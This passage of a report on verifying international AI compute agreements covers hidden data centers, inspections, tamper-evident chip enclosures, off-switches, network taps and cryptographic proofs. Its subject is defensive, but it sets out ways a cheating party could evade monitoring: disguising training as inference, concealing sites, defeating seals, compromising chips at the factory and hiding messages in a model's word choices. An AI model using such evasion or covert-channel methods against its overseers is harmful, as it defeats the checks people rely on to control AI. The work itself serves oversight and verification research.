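A chip that trains a forbidden model leaves much the same physical traces as one that answers customers' questions. Both do enormous numbers of multiplications, draw power and give off heat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that detailed power readings can't yet reliably identify what a data center is computing, even when the operator isn't trying to hide it.

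An operator who wants to disguise training has easy ways to do it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of making training run 20% slower so that it looks like inference, a delay that a government could easily tolerate. They think inspectors could detect more if the host briefly let them see the code. Inspectors would record an approved program's pattern of power use and later check that it had not changed. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might find a way to do the approved work with fewer chips while keeping the same power pattern, and nobody has established how hard that would be.

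The number of chips sets only a very loose upper limit on how much computing the host can do. In a year, the 50,000 chips could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 60 times the EU's threshold. Inspectors who know exactly how many chips are there still can't tell whether the host used one sixtieth of that capacity for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can enforce simpler rules with much more confidence. A chip that is switched off draws no power, so a temporary shutdown is easy to verify. A limit on the number of chips at a site is also easy to verify. Inspectors can also look at the cabling, since chips with only slow connections to the rest of the site are poorly suited to large training runs. To verify finer distinctions between permitted and forbidden work, they would need some way to check the computations themselves.

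### Undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Thorough inspections of declared data centers may lead a government to build a secret one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that data centers with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, mainly from satellite images, but that the search becomes intractable for smaller sites. Cooling equipment is what best distinguishes a data center from other buildings. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic and think that detection may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide groups of 5,000. A state that could train one model across 20 such sites would have 100,000 chips at work, and they expect a state to accept 30% higher costs for this.

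At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5,000 chips need only 7 megawatts, about as much as many factories use. Newer chips make computing power easier to hide because fewer are needed. By Epoch AI's production estimates, the average chip Nvidia makes in 2026 has the computing power of nearly four H100s, so about 2,600 of them would equal 10,000 H100s.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising for finding concealed sites but describe ways to evade them. A state could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant, where neither the heat nor the electricity use would stand out. It might also build under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable such sites are, and that it is unclear whether they could be large enough to train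 frontier models. Few companies have experience building them, so a government that hired one would risk a leak.

Data from the electricity grid could expose a large undeclared customer. Harack and colleagues see potential in this but expect resistance, because a detailed map of the grid would also help an attacker. The verifier also risks giving away information, since its questions may reveal what its spies already know. Suppliers' records could also point to an undeclared data center, as they can for a chip factory, because a data center needs specialized cooling and electrical equipment as well as chips. In both cases, the records are less useful in a country that makes most of its own equipment.

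The hardest site to find would probably be a small, air-cooled one inside an existing factory or military base that already uses a lot of power. Domestic or smuggled chips would leave few records abroad. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if no new chips can escape monitoring, verifiers need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. That search could be very large. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took enough chips into China in 2024 and 2025 to fill 93 sites of 5,000 chips each.

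Satellite images and power data can make a building look suspicious, but somebody has to go inside to find out what it contains. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at short notice. Short notice helps here, as it does in chip tracking, and a hurried move of hundreds of servers would be easy to spot. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a host that refuses entry has something to hide, as nuclear inspectors may do. An AI treaty could also make refusal itself a violation.

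Governments will want to limit on-site inspections, since a rival could use them to look around sites unrelated to AI. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that might contain a data center and 20 that do. Eighteen random visits would have only about a 30% chance of finding at least one. If other evidence narrowed the list to 100 buildings that included all 20, the chance would rise to 98%. Satellite images, power data and tips can therefore be valuable even when none proves anything alone.

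### Where the main studies disagree

Wasil and colleagues made an early list of ten verification methods in 2024. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two rely on chips that report their location or their activity. Wasil and colleagues considered inspections robust if the inspectors had enough access, and assumed that each method would make up for weaknesses in the others.

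Baker and colleagues are more skeptical of inspections. Their framework has six layers, each of which should be able to verify compliance on its own if fully developed:

1. security features inside the AI chips
2. devices that record data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power and other physical signals, with separate computers to check the declared work
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
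6. national intelligence

The six-layer scheme uses cameras, building checks, satellite images and searches for undeclared sites only as supplements, because a determined host can get around each one. But some of the layers also need inspectors, who would have to check sensors for tampering and track samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

If attackers can break into most computers, the first three layers are less independent than they look, because all of them need trustworthy electronics. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to circumvent these layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three depend mainly on people. Intelligence agencies might benefit from weak security, because they could break into a rival's data centers and see what is running. Harack and colleagues doubt that this would be reliable enough for a treaty. Security practices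 change, and a government may not want to reveal how it learned of a violation. A rival that expected the break-in could also plant false files.

Scher and Thiergart trust physical access more, and argue that it can often replace technology that isn't ready. They estimate that governments could begin counting chips and checking identifiers within a year, whereas secure location features on chips are at least two years away. They disagree with Baker and colleagues mostly because they rely on inspectors mainly to locate chips, while Baker and colleagues want to verify which models and data a country used.

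Harack and colleagues looked for methods that would work even under unfavorable conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. They concluded that governments can't verify rules about data-center computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Inspectors would check all the hardware at the start, then return after repairs, on request or at random. Frequent full inspections would be infeasible because there are millions of AI chips in the world.

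Those assumptions are too optimistic if cyber offense dominates. The plan relies on a neutral data center where both sides' secrets can be examined without leaking, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. The five-year estimate for checking how countries use their chips therefore looks optimistic. Inspectors don't need that data center to count the chips, and could start as soon as governments let them in.

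### Are inspectors a spying risk?

A host may worry that inspectors will use their visits to gather other information. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack him. AI data centers could also become targets in a war.

Harack and colleagues reply that an inspector walking through a data center sees very little beyond the layout, hardware and connections he came to check. He can't read model weights by looking at a server. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors visited much more sensitive places, after long negotiations over what they could see. As for revealing locations, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The largest AI sites are already visible by satellite.

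The equipment inspectors bring is a more serious danger than what they see. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip, even one with confidential computing. A meter that records only averages over several minutes avoids this problem and can still be used to estimate how many chips are running. Inspectors could leave the meters at the site without any network connection and read them under the host's supervision, as the IAEA does with its devices. Nobody would need to plug anything into the host's computers, and the host could take apart a random sample of the meters to look for hidden functions.

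Military sites are the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near that equipment. If a suspicious building is on a military base, the two sides can use managed access, in which the host escorts the inspectors, covers unrelated equipment and limits what they may measure. The inspectors still need to see enough to tell whether the building contains AI chips, so a host that also covered the server racks would in effect be refusing the inspection.

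## Why accept tamper evidence instead of tamper-proofing?

Inspectors can't stay in every data center, so for most of the year the host has unsupervised access to the meters, cameras and seals they leave behind. A leading state's laboratories can probably get into any of this equipment, but it is much harder to change something inside and put everything back so that an inspector notices nothing.

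*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes several levels of protection. A tamper-proof device withstands every relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant device takes more resources to break than some attackers have. An attacker may be able to break into a tamper-evident device, but an inspector can tell quickly and cheaply that somebody has attacked it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an intrusion, for instance by deleting its keys.

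Which level of tamper protection a device needs depends on its purpose. Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs. If a chip is supposed to stop at the limit, an owner who disables the stopping circuit can train as much as he likes, even if a broken seal reveals the tampering. If the chip only counts operations and reports them, tampering lets him send a false report, which helps him only while the verifier believes it. Evidence of tampering is therefore enough to deter a covert adversary, who cheats only if he expects to stay hidden.

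Protecting model weights requires preventing tampering, because a thief keeps the copied weights even if the theft is later detected. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed for this purpose, with strict internal partitions, one-way data links and mathematical proofs about the software. They are meant to keep foreign states out rather than show them what the owner is doing.

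### How inspectors read the hardware

The simplest protection is a seal across a case or door. A more elaborate one is an enclosure with a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which sensors measure continuously. Other sensors send radio waves inside the enclosure and detect changes in the echoes.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing variations into a secret key. If the variations are in the enclosure's wall, the device can measure them and recreate its key each time it starts, so it doesn't need a battery to protect a stored key. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recreate the key.

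Some enclosures also respond to an intrusion by erasing the keys or destroying the chip. They may destroy it with a surge of stored electricity, one-way fuses or a thin layer of material that burns the silicon.

| Protection | What the inspector checks | Innocent explanation for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Whether it matches photographs from the last visit | Wear or a careless repair |
| Enclosure with sensors | The alarm record, and whether the sensors and battery still work | Power loss or overheating |
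| PUF in the enclosure wall | Whether the device can sign a fresh random number | Aging or accidental damage |
| Circuit that erases keys | Whether the device can still sign | A faulty sensor |
| Circuit that disables the chip | Whether the chip runs, then its remains in a laboratory | Ordinary chip failure |

Every alarm in the table could also have an innocent cause. If accidents trip the alarms on 0.1% of 100,000 enclosures in a year, inspectors will have 100 cases to investigate, and a host could hide a few deliberate break-ins among them. Those break-ins wouldn't free enough chips for a large training run, but they might free enough to run a stolen model.

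### The flexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put such protections around AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines a design in which an enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small second chip called the guarantee processor. This processor checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result, so the owner doesn't have to reveal the model or the training data.

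*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how guarantee processors could add up the computing that went into a model. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. Each guarantee processor would therefore keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the list with the data. The receiver would update an entry only if the new number was higher. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

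An owner could still split a large run into smaller ones by taking a half-trained model out and bringing it back as "new" data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding outside data for several months unless an auditor has examined it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take at least 30 months.

Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, because nobody could tamper with large numbers of devices undetected. Tamper evidence isn't enough for promises about future use, since a government may break its promise openly. To enforce such promises, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker can get around the rules.

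Tamper evidence requires less of the enclosure than the FlexHEG project's original goal did. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) aimed for chips that would resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries". By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably break the best existing enclosures, though they couldn't estimate the cost per device. They knew of only four products with the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but an older IBM device had failed.

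AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security chips that most existing enclosures protect. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid carry the heat out without leaving an opening for tools. Chips also break down often. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unplanned stops to hardware. Every repair that opens an enclosure gives the host a chance to tamper. Putting spare chips inside a larger enclosure would reduce repairs, but a single break-in would then expose more chips.

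Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. If manufacturers instead built flexHEG into new chips, those chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier development. The project's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks very unlikely, since Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had yet built the full design or tested it against physical attack.

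### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" means little until one says who is attacking, and sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack the software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also attack some chips physically with commercially available equipment. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, reconstruct its design and alter individual circuits.

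For the first two tiers, Ansari wants protection that makes cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, the protection only needs to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, because Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of chips one at a time.

That last judgment may be too confident. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state which finds a weakness could make the attack routine. If each attack cost $5,000, altering 10,000 chips would cost $50 million, about a sixth of the roughly $300 million that the chips themselves would cost at the smuggling prices mentioned earlier. The fear of discovery would then deter the state more than the expense. A secret workshop that opened thousands of enclosures would need staff, equipment and a steady flow of chips out of the data center and back, which cameras, inspectors or informants might notice.

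### Compromise at the factory

A state can avoid that work by compromising the supply chain. If it hides a flaw in a chip's design, or adds one at the foundry or packaging plant, every chip in the production run may carry it. The seals stay intact because nobody has opened them. Among the parties to a treaty, the country that makes the chips has the best opportunity to do this, so its rivals have good reason to distrust chips they didn't make.

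*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single countermeasure is enough. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) explains that buyers usually can't see inside a commercial chip and have no known-good copy to compare it with. Most methods for finding hidden circuits therefore don't work for them. Engineers have begun using AI to look for flaws before manufacture, but *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists hallucination and the lack of reliable benchmarks as open problems.

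A jointly supervised factory would let inspectors check more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one where each major bloc keeps staff on site and a separate organization tests the finished devices. Inspectors select about one device in 1,000 at random, trigger its tamper response, and compare detailed images of some of the chips with the agreed design. If 1,000 devices are compromised, this sample has a 63% chance of including at least one.

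Sampling has a more than 99.99% chance of catching an attacker who needs 10,000 compromised devices, but only a 1% chance if the attacker needs ten. It therefore protects well against large-scale secret training but poorly against model theft, which may require only one device. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing devices to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't count on receiving the ones it had altered. Sampling also depends on the laboratory recognizing the flaw, which gets harder as chips become more complex.

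Rival blocs could instead each make a guarantee processor and put both in every device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could falsify a report through its own processor alone. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which a treaty could probably bear.

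### Why off-switches need more

A remote off-switch is supposed to stop an owner who doesn't want to stop, so evidence of tampering isn't enough. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) develops the design mentioned earlier, in which license-checking blocks are scattered across the chip and each controls a circuit the chip needs. A signed license gives the blocks an allowance that falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the blocks shut down their circuits and the chip stops working. Ansari doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

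Hackers who stole the licensing authority's signing key could license any chip, and hackers who blocked its messages could shut down compliant data centers.

Splitting the authority among several governments makes theft harder but can make outages worse. If five governments must all approve a license, a thief needs five keys, but any one government can halt everyone's chips by refusing or going offline. If any three of the five are enough, a thief needs only three keys, but it takes three absent signers to stop renewals. Neither arrangement helps if someone breaks the signature algorithm.

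Erasing keys is also a weak way to disable chips if secrets leak easily. A designer can encrypt the firmware a chip needs so that the chip can decrypt it only while its enclosure is intact. Petrie and Aarne point out that one leaked unencrypted copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could let an attacker re-enable every chip whose enclosure they had opened. Physically destroying the chip avoids this problem but makes false alarms very expensive. The flexHEG design keeps the destruction circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger destruction over a network.

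Even if off-switches worked, many governments would reject them. Ansari notes that the IAEA can't shut down a member's nuclear plants remotely, and expects countries that import chips to resist giving that power to the few countries that make them. A state that feared a shutdown in a crisis would also have a strong reason to develop its own chips.

### What is ready

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 governance mechanisms based on computing hardware. Some appear more than once below because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

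| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud usage records; recognizing training in cooperative data centers; power monitoring; trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Recognizing disguised training; identity checks on cloud customers; software location checks; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware; external limits on cluster size; wider controls on chipmaking |
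| Needs research and development | Compute meters on chips; private proof of what a chip ran; proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEG; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval; networking limits inside chips |

For a treaty with many members, Ansari would combine on-chip meters, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches, inspections and controls on chipmaking. The first four still need research and development. Inspectors could start now, and governments already restrict some chipmaking equipment. Domestic regulators are in a much better position because they can rely mainly on cloud records, identity checks and the power to cut off customers.

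One researcher made these ratings from the literature, without a panel of experts, and parts of them are already out of date. Ansari describes confidential computing as limited to single chips, but VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system extends it across a rack of 72 chips. But frontier training uses thousands of chips, and a commercial security feature may not be secure against a state that owns the rack.

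The gap is also smaller for a treaty that limits only the number of chips, because inspections, registries and power meters are ready or nearly ready.

### When the evidence fails

Tamper evidence may arrive too late. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold. If inspectors come every three months, a host could open the enclosures after one visit and finish training well before the next. Continuous video would shorten the delay, as would requiring every chip to regularly send a signed message that all is well. The verifier could then investigate chips that stop reporting within days, which is fast enough to interrupt a month of training but not to stop someone from copying a model's weights in an afternoon.

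Inspectors also have to examine enough devices. A host might report the chips it has altered as lost or broken, so Aarne and Petrie want every failed device sent to a trusted facility and destroyed. Under the deny-by-default rule, a missing chip would also count against the host. Random checks work here much as they do in chip tracking, provided the inspectors choose the devices and the registry is complete.

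Seals have a poor record in other fields. Petrie and Aarne mention that people have apparently found ways around some of the Cold War seals that inspectors relied on for nuclear materials. They reply that defeating seals across a large share of a data center undetected would be much harder than defeating one. That is true if each seal takes skilled work and carries some risk of a mistake. If a state has practiced until its method works every time, more seals of the same type add little. Inspectors should therefore vary the designs, have outside teams attack them before use, and not rely on seals alone. Cankaya likewise doesn't count on seals or PUFs as the only defense against tampering.

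When attackers usually win, the most serious problem is that a hacker can take over the guarantee processor through its data connection and make it sign false reports without breaking a seal. Engineers can make this harder by keeping the processor small, publishing its design and proving important parts of its software correct. Inspectors can also take randomly chosen devices to a laboratory and compare the stored software with the approved version, although a careful intruder might remove his code before they arrive.

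An intact enclosure shows that nobody has opened it, but not that the reports from inside are true. The verifier still needs to compare them with power readings and other evidence from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) goes further by proposing a system that doesn't need a processor both sides trust.

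## Can rivals check each other's computing without trusted chips?

Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent about three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust. According to Cankaya, they have failed with all but extremely simple chips. AI chips have billions of transistors, so Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on one they both trust. Inspectors' power meters don't solve the problem either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that they don't confirm that a declared computation ran.

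Cankaya's June 2026 working paper proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Each relies on computers it made itself, and the two compare results. The only parts both must trust contain no digital logic, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibers, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be the prover in its own data centers and the verifier in the other's.

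The system is meant to check compliance with rules about particular uses, such as that a data center runs only approved models or that nobody uses them for covert influence campaigns. Measuring total computing would help little in checking either rule, so Cankaya wants evidence about each piece of work.

### How a hash commits the owner

The evidence consists of hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

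Suppose a data center's owner sends the verifier the hash of a record on Monday, and on Friday the verifier asks to check the record. The owner can't substitute a less incriminating record, because its hash would be different. The hash is therefore a commitment, which fixes the record's contents without revealing them. If the record can only be "yes" or "no", though, the verifier can hash both words and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

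Hashing needs no secret key, so hackers have none to steal. But a mathematical weakness in the hash function might let the owner find a false record that matches an old hash.

Commitments also let two rivals produce a random number that neither controls. Each rival picks a number in secret and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the rivals reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If one side picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random if at least one side chose at random. Cankaya and colleagues use such numbers to overwrite parts of network messages where the owner could otherwise hide information.

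### One request, step by step

Cankaya follows a single request to an AI model through the system:

1. The request reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips through an optical fiber, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies traffic, captures both along with everything else on the fiber.
2. The tap divides the traffic into slices and hashes each one without interpreting it. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
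3. A splitter gives the owner the same hashes. The owner recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the traffic on site and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated environment inside the data center.
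6. The owner supplies the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the work.
7. At least three computers check the traffic against the hashes, run the model again and look for violations. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
8. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the isolated environment, and both sides see it.

The verdict can be just the list of hashes that passed. Customers' messages and model weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

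An owner who can't produce a record, or produces one that doesn't match its hash, fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because the owner may have lied about the settings or run something else, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three computers disagree, no verdict is released and the parties also investigate.

### Simple recorders and powerful checkers

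A tap has to handle all traffic at full network speed, all year, in a building the verifier doesn't control. Cankaya therefore wants circuitry that can only divide and hash traffic, with no software for a hacker to change. In an earlier note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that such circuitry could be simple enough for people to inspect physically.

The isolated environment must run large AI models and whatever software the treaty requires, so its computers are complex and easier to attack. But they process only a small sample, have no customers waiting, and may fit into three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data center. Keeping them separate from the taps also lets the parties change the rules by installing new software, without replacing recording equipment.

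Cankaya also wants duplicate taps from different makers. Taps that work correctly produce the same hash from the same traffic, so a compromised one will stand out.

Rerunning a large model at speed requires powerful AI chips, which at least one side will distrust. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer give such a chip the inputs but withhold the answer the owner claimed, so that a compromised chip can't just repeat it. However, the owner chooses many of the inputs and might hide the answer in them. A chip from a maker with no reason to help the owner would be safer.

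### What a cheating owner would have to do

Switching off a tap doesn't help a cheating owner, because the verifier will notice the missing hashes. To cheat undetected, the owner would have to make rival-built taps produce false but plausible hashes, and then get several differently built computers to accept matching false records.

Bypassing the taps may be easier. An owner could run a secret job on monitored chips and send the results out through an unrecorded cable, a radio signal or small changes in the building's power use. Guards and cameras therefore have to watch the perimeter, the taps' wiring and everyone who handles equipment. The verifier also installs radio and sound sensors. Jammers and power-line filters can weaken the hidden channels that remain.

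Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep these channels below a kilobit per second than to eliminate them. At that speed, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leak out. But the same channel could carry about 11 megabytes of text a day, which is plenty for the findings of a secret research project.

The owner could also hide messages in a model's ordinary answers. Models usually pick each next word at random from several plausible ones, and the owner could rig those choices to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that existing methods of checking would still let through about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. They assume the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the owner controls every answer, but even 1%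 of that rate would be far above the kilobit target.

Taps at the edge of a data center also can't detect secret work that stays inside. As an optional check, Cankaya proposes filling the machines' memory with random data and requiring them to return randomly chosen pieces immediately. A machine using that memory for other work would take longer to respond because it would have to fetch the data from elsewhere. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's over a network.

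### What a spying verifier would have to do

The verifier's hardware handles the owner's secrets, so the owner needs protection too. To steal weights, the verifier would have to send them over a fiber the owner is monitoring, transmit them through the walls, or recruit an inspector or guard. Cankaya suggests drawing inspection teams from diverse backgrounds so that their members watch one another.

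A monitored fiber could still carry a hidden message in the timing or color of the light. The owner therefore converts the outgoing signal to electricity and resends it as new light with different timing. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which confirms that the owner changed nothing else.

A malicious computer could also leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the two sides need to agree in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious for the isolated environment, so that environment needs stricter shielding than the rest of the building.

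### Can a rerun give exactly the same answer?

Exact reruns would leave no room to hide anything in a model's answers, but they are hard to achieve because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many processors, and the order of additions can change with the software or the number of requests processed together.

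*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs matched in every bit when they used the same chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and number of simultaneous requests. The only exceptions were a few routines in which processors add to the same total in no fixed order. Of these conditions, only the number of simultaneous requests changes during normal operation, so the owner has to log one extra number for each step.

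A verifier doesn't need the same hardware as the chips' owner. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact output of several Nvidia chips. This makes rounding errors useful evidence, because an owner who lies about the chip or software will probably produce errors that differ from the program's prediction. The program has reproduced a full pass only through a small model with 4 billion parameters, and Cankaya has not optimized it for speed.

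A reader of Cankaya's draft objected online that exact reruns would force data centers to freeze their whole software stack or recheck it after every update. After Cankaya described these results, the reader dropped the objection for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

### What enclaves and proofs require people to trust

Confidential computing relies on secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that sign statements about the code they run. Nvidia already sells AI chips with them. But *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that their guarantees fail if the data center's operator and the chip's maker collude. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud provider must also protect the hardware from physical attack. A company that rents servers may accept these conditions. For a treaty, however, Cankaya assumes that a government and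 all its companies may cheat together, so China would have to trust an American operator and Nvidia not to collude.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because its validity doesn't depend on who made the chips. It shows that a model the prover has committed to produced a given answer, without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. For example, if someone claims that C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers x and compare A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Proof systems apply similar random tests to a whole model.

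Producing the proof is still slow, but proving times have fallen quickly. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, partly thanks to a newer chip. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that length. Sable's proofs leak some information, and about 20,000 of them could expose a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends it for open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a 400-billion-parameter model, but only for passages of 1,024 tokens. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same input.

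The computing needed for such proofs is manageable if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculated that, at zkLLM's speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could generate proofs for about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules. The calculation assumes a 13-billion-parameter model, and Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need about ten times as many chips.

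The bigger problem is that these proofs cover a simplified version of the model, which uses whole numbers to avoid rounding differences. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Either the owner would have to serve customers the simplified model, or the verifier would have to accept many mismatches. Song's system instead proves random pieces of the original calculation. It took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and its default settings would let a provider skip almost half of the work on every answer. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computing. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only sampled parts of a model, and its largest test was one run with 70 billion parameters.

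In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated proofs of inference as still needing research and development, and found no product from any of the four vendors it examined. It also objected that the overhead of proofs is orders of magnitude too high. Sable's overhead weakens that objection, at least for sampled checks, but Sable is research code that is only weeks old. Proofs can't replace taps and guards, because a proof that one answer is genuine does not rule out other work on the same chips.

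Proving how a model was trained is harder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs about the finished model, which take less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops the second kind, which can show that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. The computation this proof requires doesn't grow with the length of training, but the score alone would not show how much computing the developer used, which is what most proposed limits concern.

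Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check the training steps themselves. They cite an estimate that earlier methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In their design, the developer commits to the data, starting weights and model structure before training. During the run, the developer hashes intermediate results, and taps record traffic between servers. An auditor then picks steps at random, the developer reruns them, and a proof system checks random parts of the results against the hashes.

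They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of the proofs, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread across data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, so the first version would miss much of the training that a treaty would be meant to limit.

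| Method | What the verifier must trust | Cost and readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning sampled work in isolation | Its own computers, the guards and simple optical parts | Target below 10% of hardware cost; components and small demonstrations only |
| Secure enclaves | The chip's maker and the operator not to collude | On sale now |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | The mathematics and the checking software | Roughly 40 to 90 times the cost of the work proved; research code |
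| Proofs of training steps | The mathematics, the software and the taps | Estimated 2–10% added to training, plus proofs; years away |

Rerunning work in isolation seems the most practical of these methods for a treaty that starts soon, because it can use ordinary AI chips and doesn't require either side to trust the other's manufacturers. The isolated environment is the part most exposed to spying, so Cankaya treats proofs, which could later replace it, as plan B.

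### What is still untested

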